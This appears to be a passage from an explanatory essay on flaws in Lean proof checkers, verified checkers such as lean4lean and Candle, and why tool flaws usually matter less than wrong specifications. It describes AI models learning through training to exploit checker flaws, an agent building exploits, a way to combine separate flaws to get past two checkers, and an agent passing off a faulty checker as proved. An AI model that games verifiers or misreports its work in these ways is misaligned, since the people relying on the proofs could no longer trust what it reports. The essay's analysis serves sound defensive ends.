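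A second checker adds less assurance if it copies the first. Carneiro's lean4lean, which he wrote in Lean, follows the official kernel so closely that Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls it "not really an independent implementation". lean4lean also shared the official kernel's Collatz flaw.

lean4lean has a different purpose, which is to let people prove that the checker itself is correct. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reported proofs about parts of the kernel. The program ran only 20% to 50% slower than the official one and could check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a checker that already has a correctness proof, and his company uses it. He published the Collatz disproof partly to publicise that company, so he had a commercial reason to show up a flaw in an unverified kernel.

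A verified checker removes coding errors like the one behind the disproof, but people still have to trust the logic it implements. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The proof that the checker is correct also had to be checked using some other tool, compiler and processor, though a fault in any of these would do harm only if it concealed an error in the checker.

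Some tools check a proof in a simpler form. One translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler ones, where a mistake is easier to detect. After Selsam reported one of the September flaws, an OpenAI agent built two exploits for it, and both nanoda and the translation tool caught them.

### Proofs selected for passing

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only one false proof in a million will then pass both:

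(1/1,000) · (1/1,000) = 1/1,000,000.

This calculation is right for accidental errors. An AI that searches for false proofs can get past both checkers much more easily, because it can look for a flaw in each one separately and then combine the two. If each flaw takes about 1,000 attempts to find, the pair takes about 2,000 attempts instead of a million. Both flaws have to be usable in the same proof, which won't always be possible, but it was in the Collatz disproof. That proof contained a faulty expression in a place that Lean's kernel never checked, and the expression was one that the old version of nanoda would accept.

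Training can teach a model to exploit flaws in a proof checker without anyone intending it. Developers reward models for proofs that a checker accepts. If the statement is false, no valid proof exists, so only attempts that exploit a flaw earn a reward. Adding a second checker makes such attempts rarer, but training then rewards whatever gets past both.

Max and Thomas, who both work with formal methods, have bet $256 on whether someone will publish, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but is wrong. The cause could be either a flaw in Lean or a subtle mistake in the proof's statement, and the proof must fool experienced Lean programmers for at least 48 hours to count. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Max predicts that this will happen. He expects training on theorem proving to produce models that cheat, as other reinforcement learning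 has.

Thomas, who reviews Lean code professionally, also expects more flaws and more cheating. He took the other side because he thinks experts will notice them. To escape notice, a false proof has to look normal however it is inspected, and exploits tend to break easily. For example, when someone writes out the definition behind the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Anyone who reviewed that disproof, including Claude, could find the trick.

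Thomas's argument is convincing for a proof of a famous conjecture, which many experts will examine. It is less reassuring for a company that receives 600,000 lines of proof about an image decoder and has nobody to read them. Thomas worries about this too, because a small exploit is much harder to find in a very large proof.

### How often tool flaws matter

For proofs that people write in good faith, tool flaws seem to matter far less than wrong specifications and bad connections to other software. The audit of CLEVER found that half of its specifications were arguably wrong, although they were written in good faith. The three September flaws in Lean, by contrast, required deliberately constructed input. Most of the bugs in the Fonseca study were also in specifications or connecting code. These studies looked for different things in different systems, so their results can't be combined into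 a ratio, but they all support this conclusion.

Runtimes and compilers are a bigger concern than kernels because an attacker can reach them through ordinary data. One bad file was enough to exploit lean-zip's runtime, while an attacker exploiting a kernel flaw would have to get a false proof into the company's build.

Tool flaws are also easier to repair. Once the developers fix a kernel, everyone can recheck their old proofs with it. Lean Kernel Arena estimates that checking all of mathlib takes about 34 minutes of processor time with the official kernel and about one minute with the fastest checker. A mistake in a company's payment rule affects only that company, but someone there has to notice it, and a new version of Lean won't help.

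Kernel flaws matter more when an AI writes both the program and the proof and nobody reads either, because an agent under pressure to deliver could use one to pass off a faulty checker as a proved one. The company can make this much harder by writing the theorem statement itself and running comparator with up-to-date copies of both kernels. An outsider trying to steal the company's money would still find the missing rule about payees easier to exploit than a kernel flaw.
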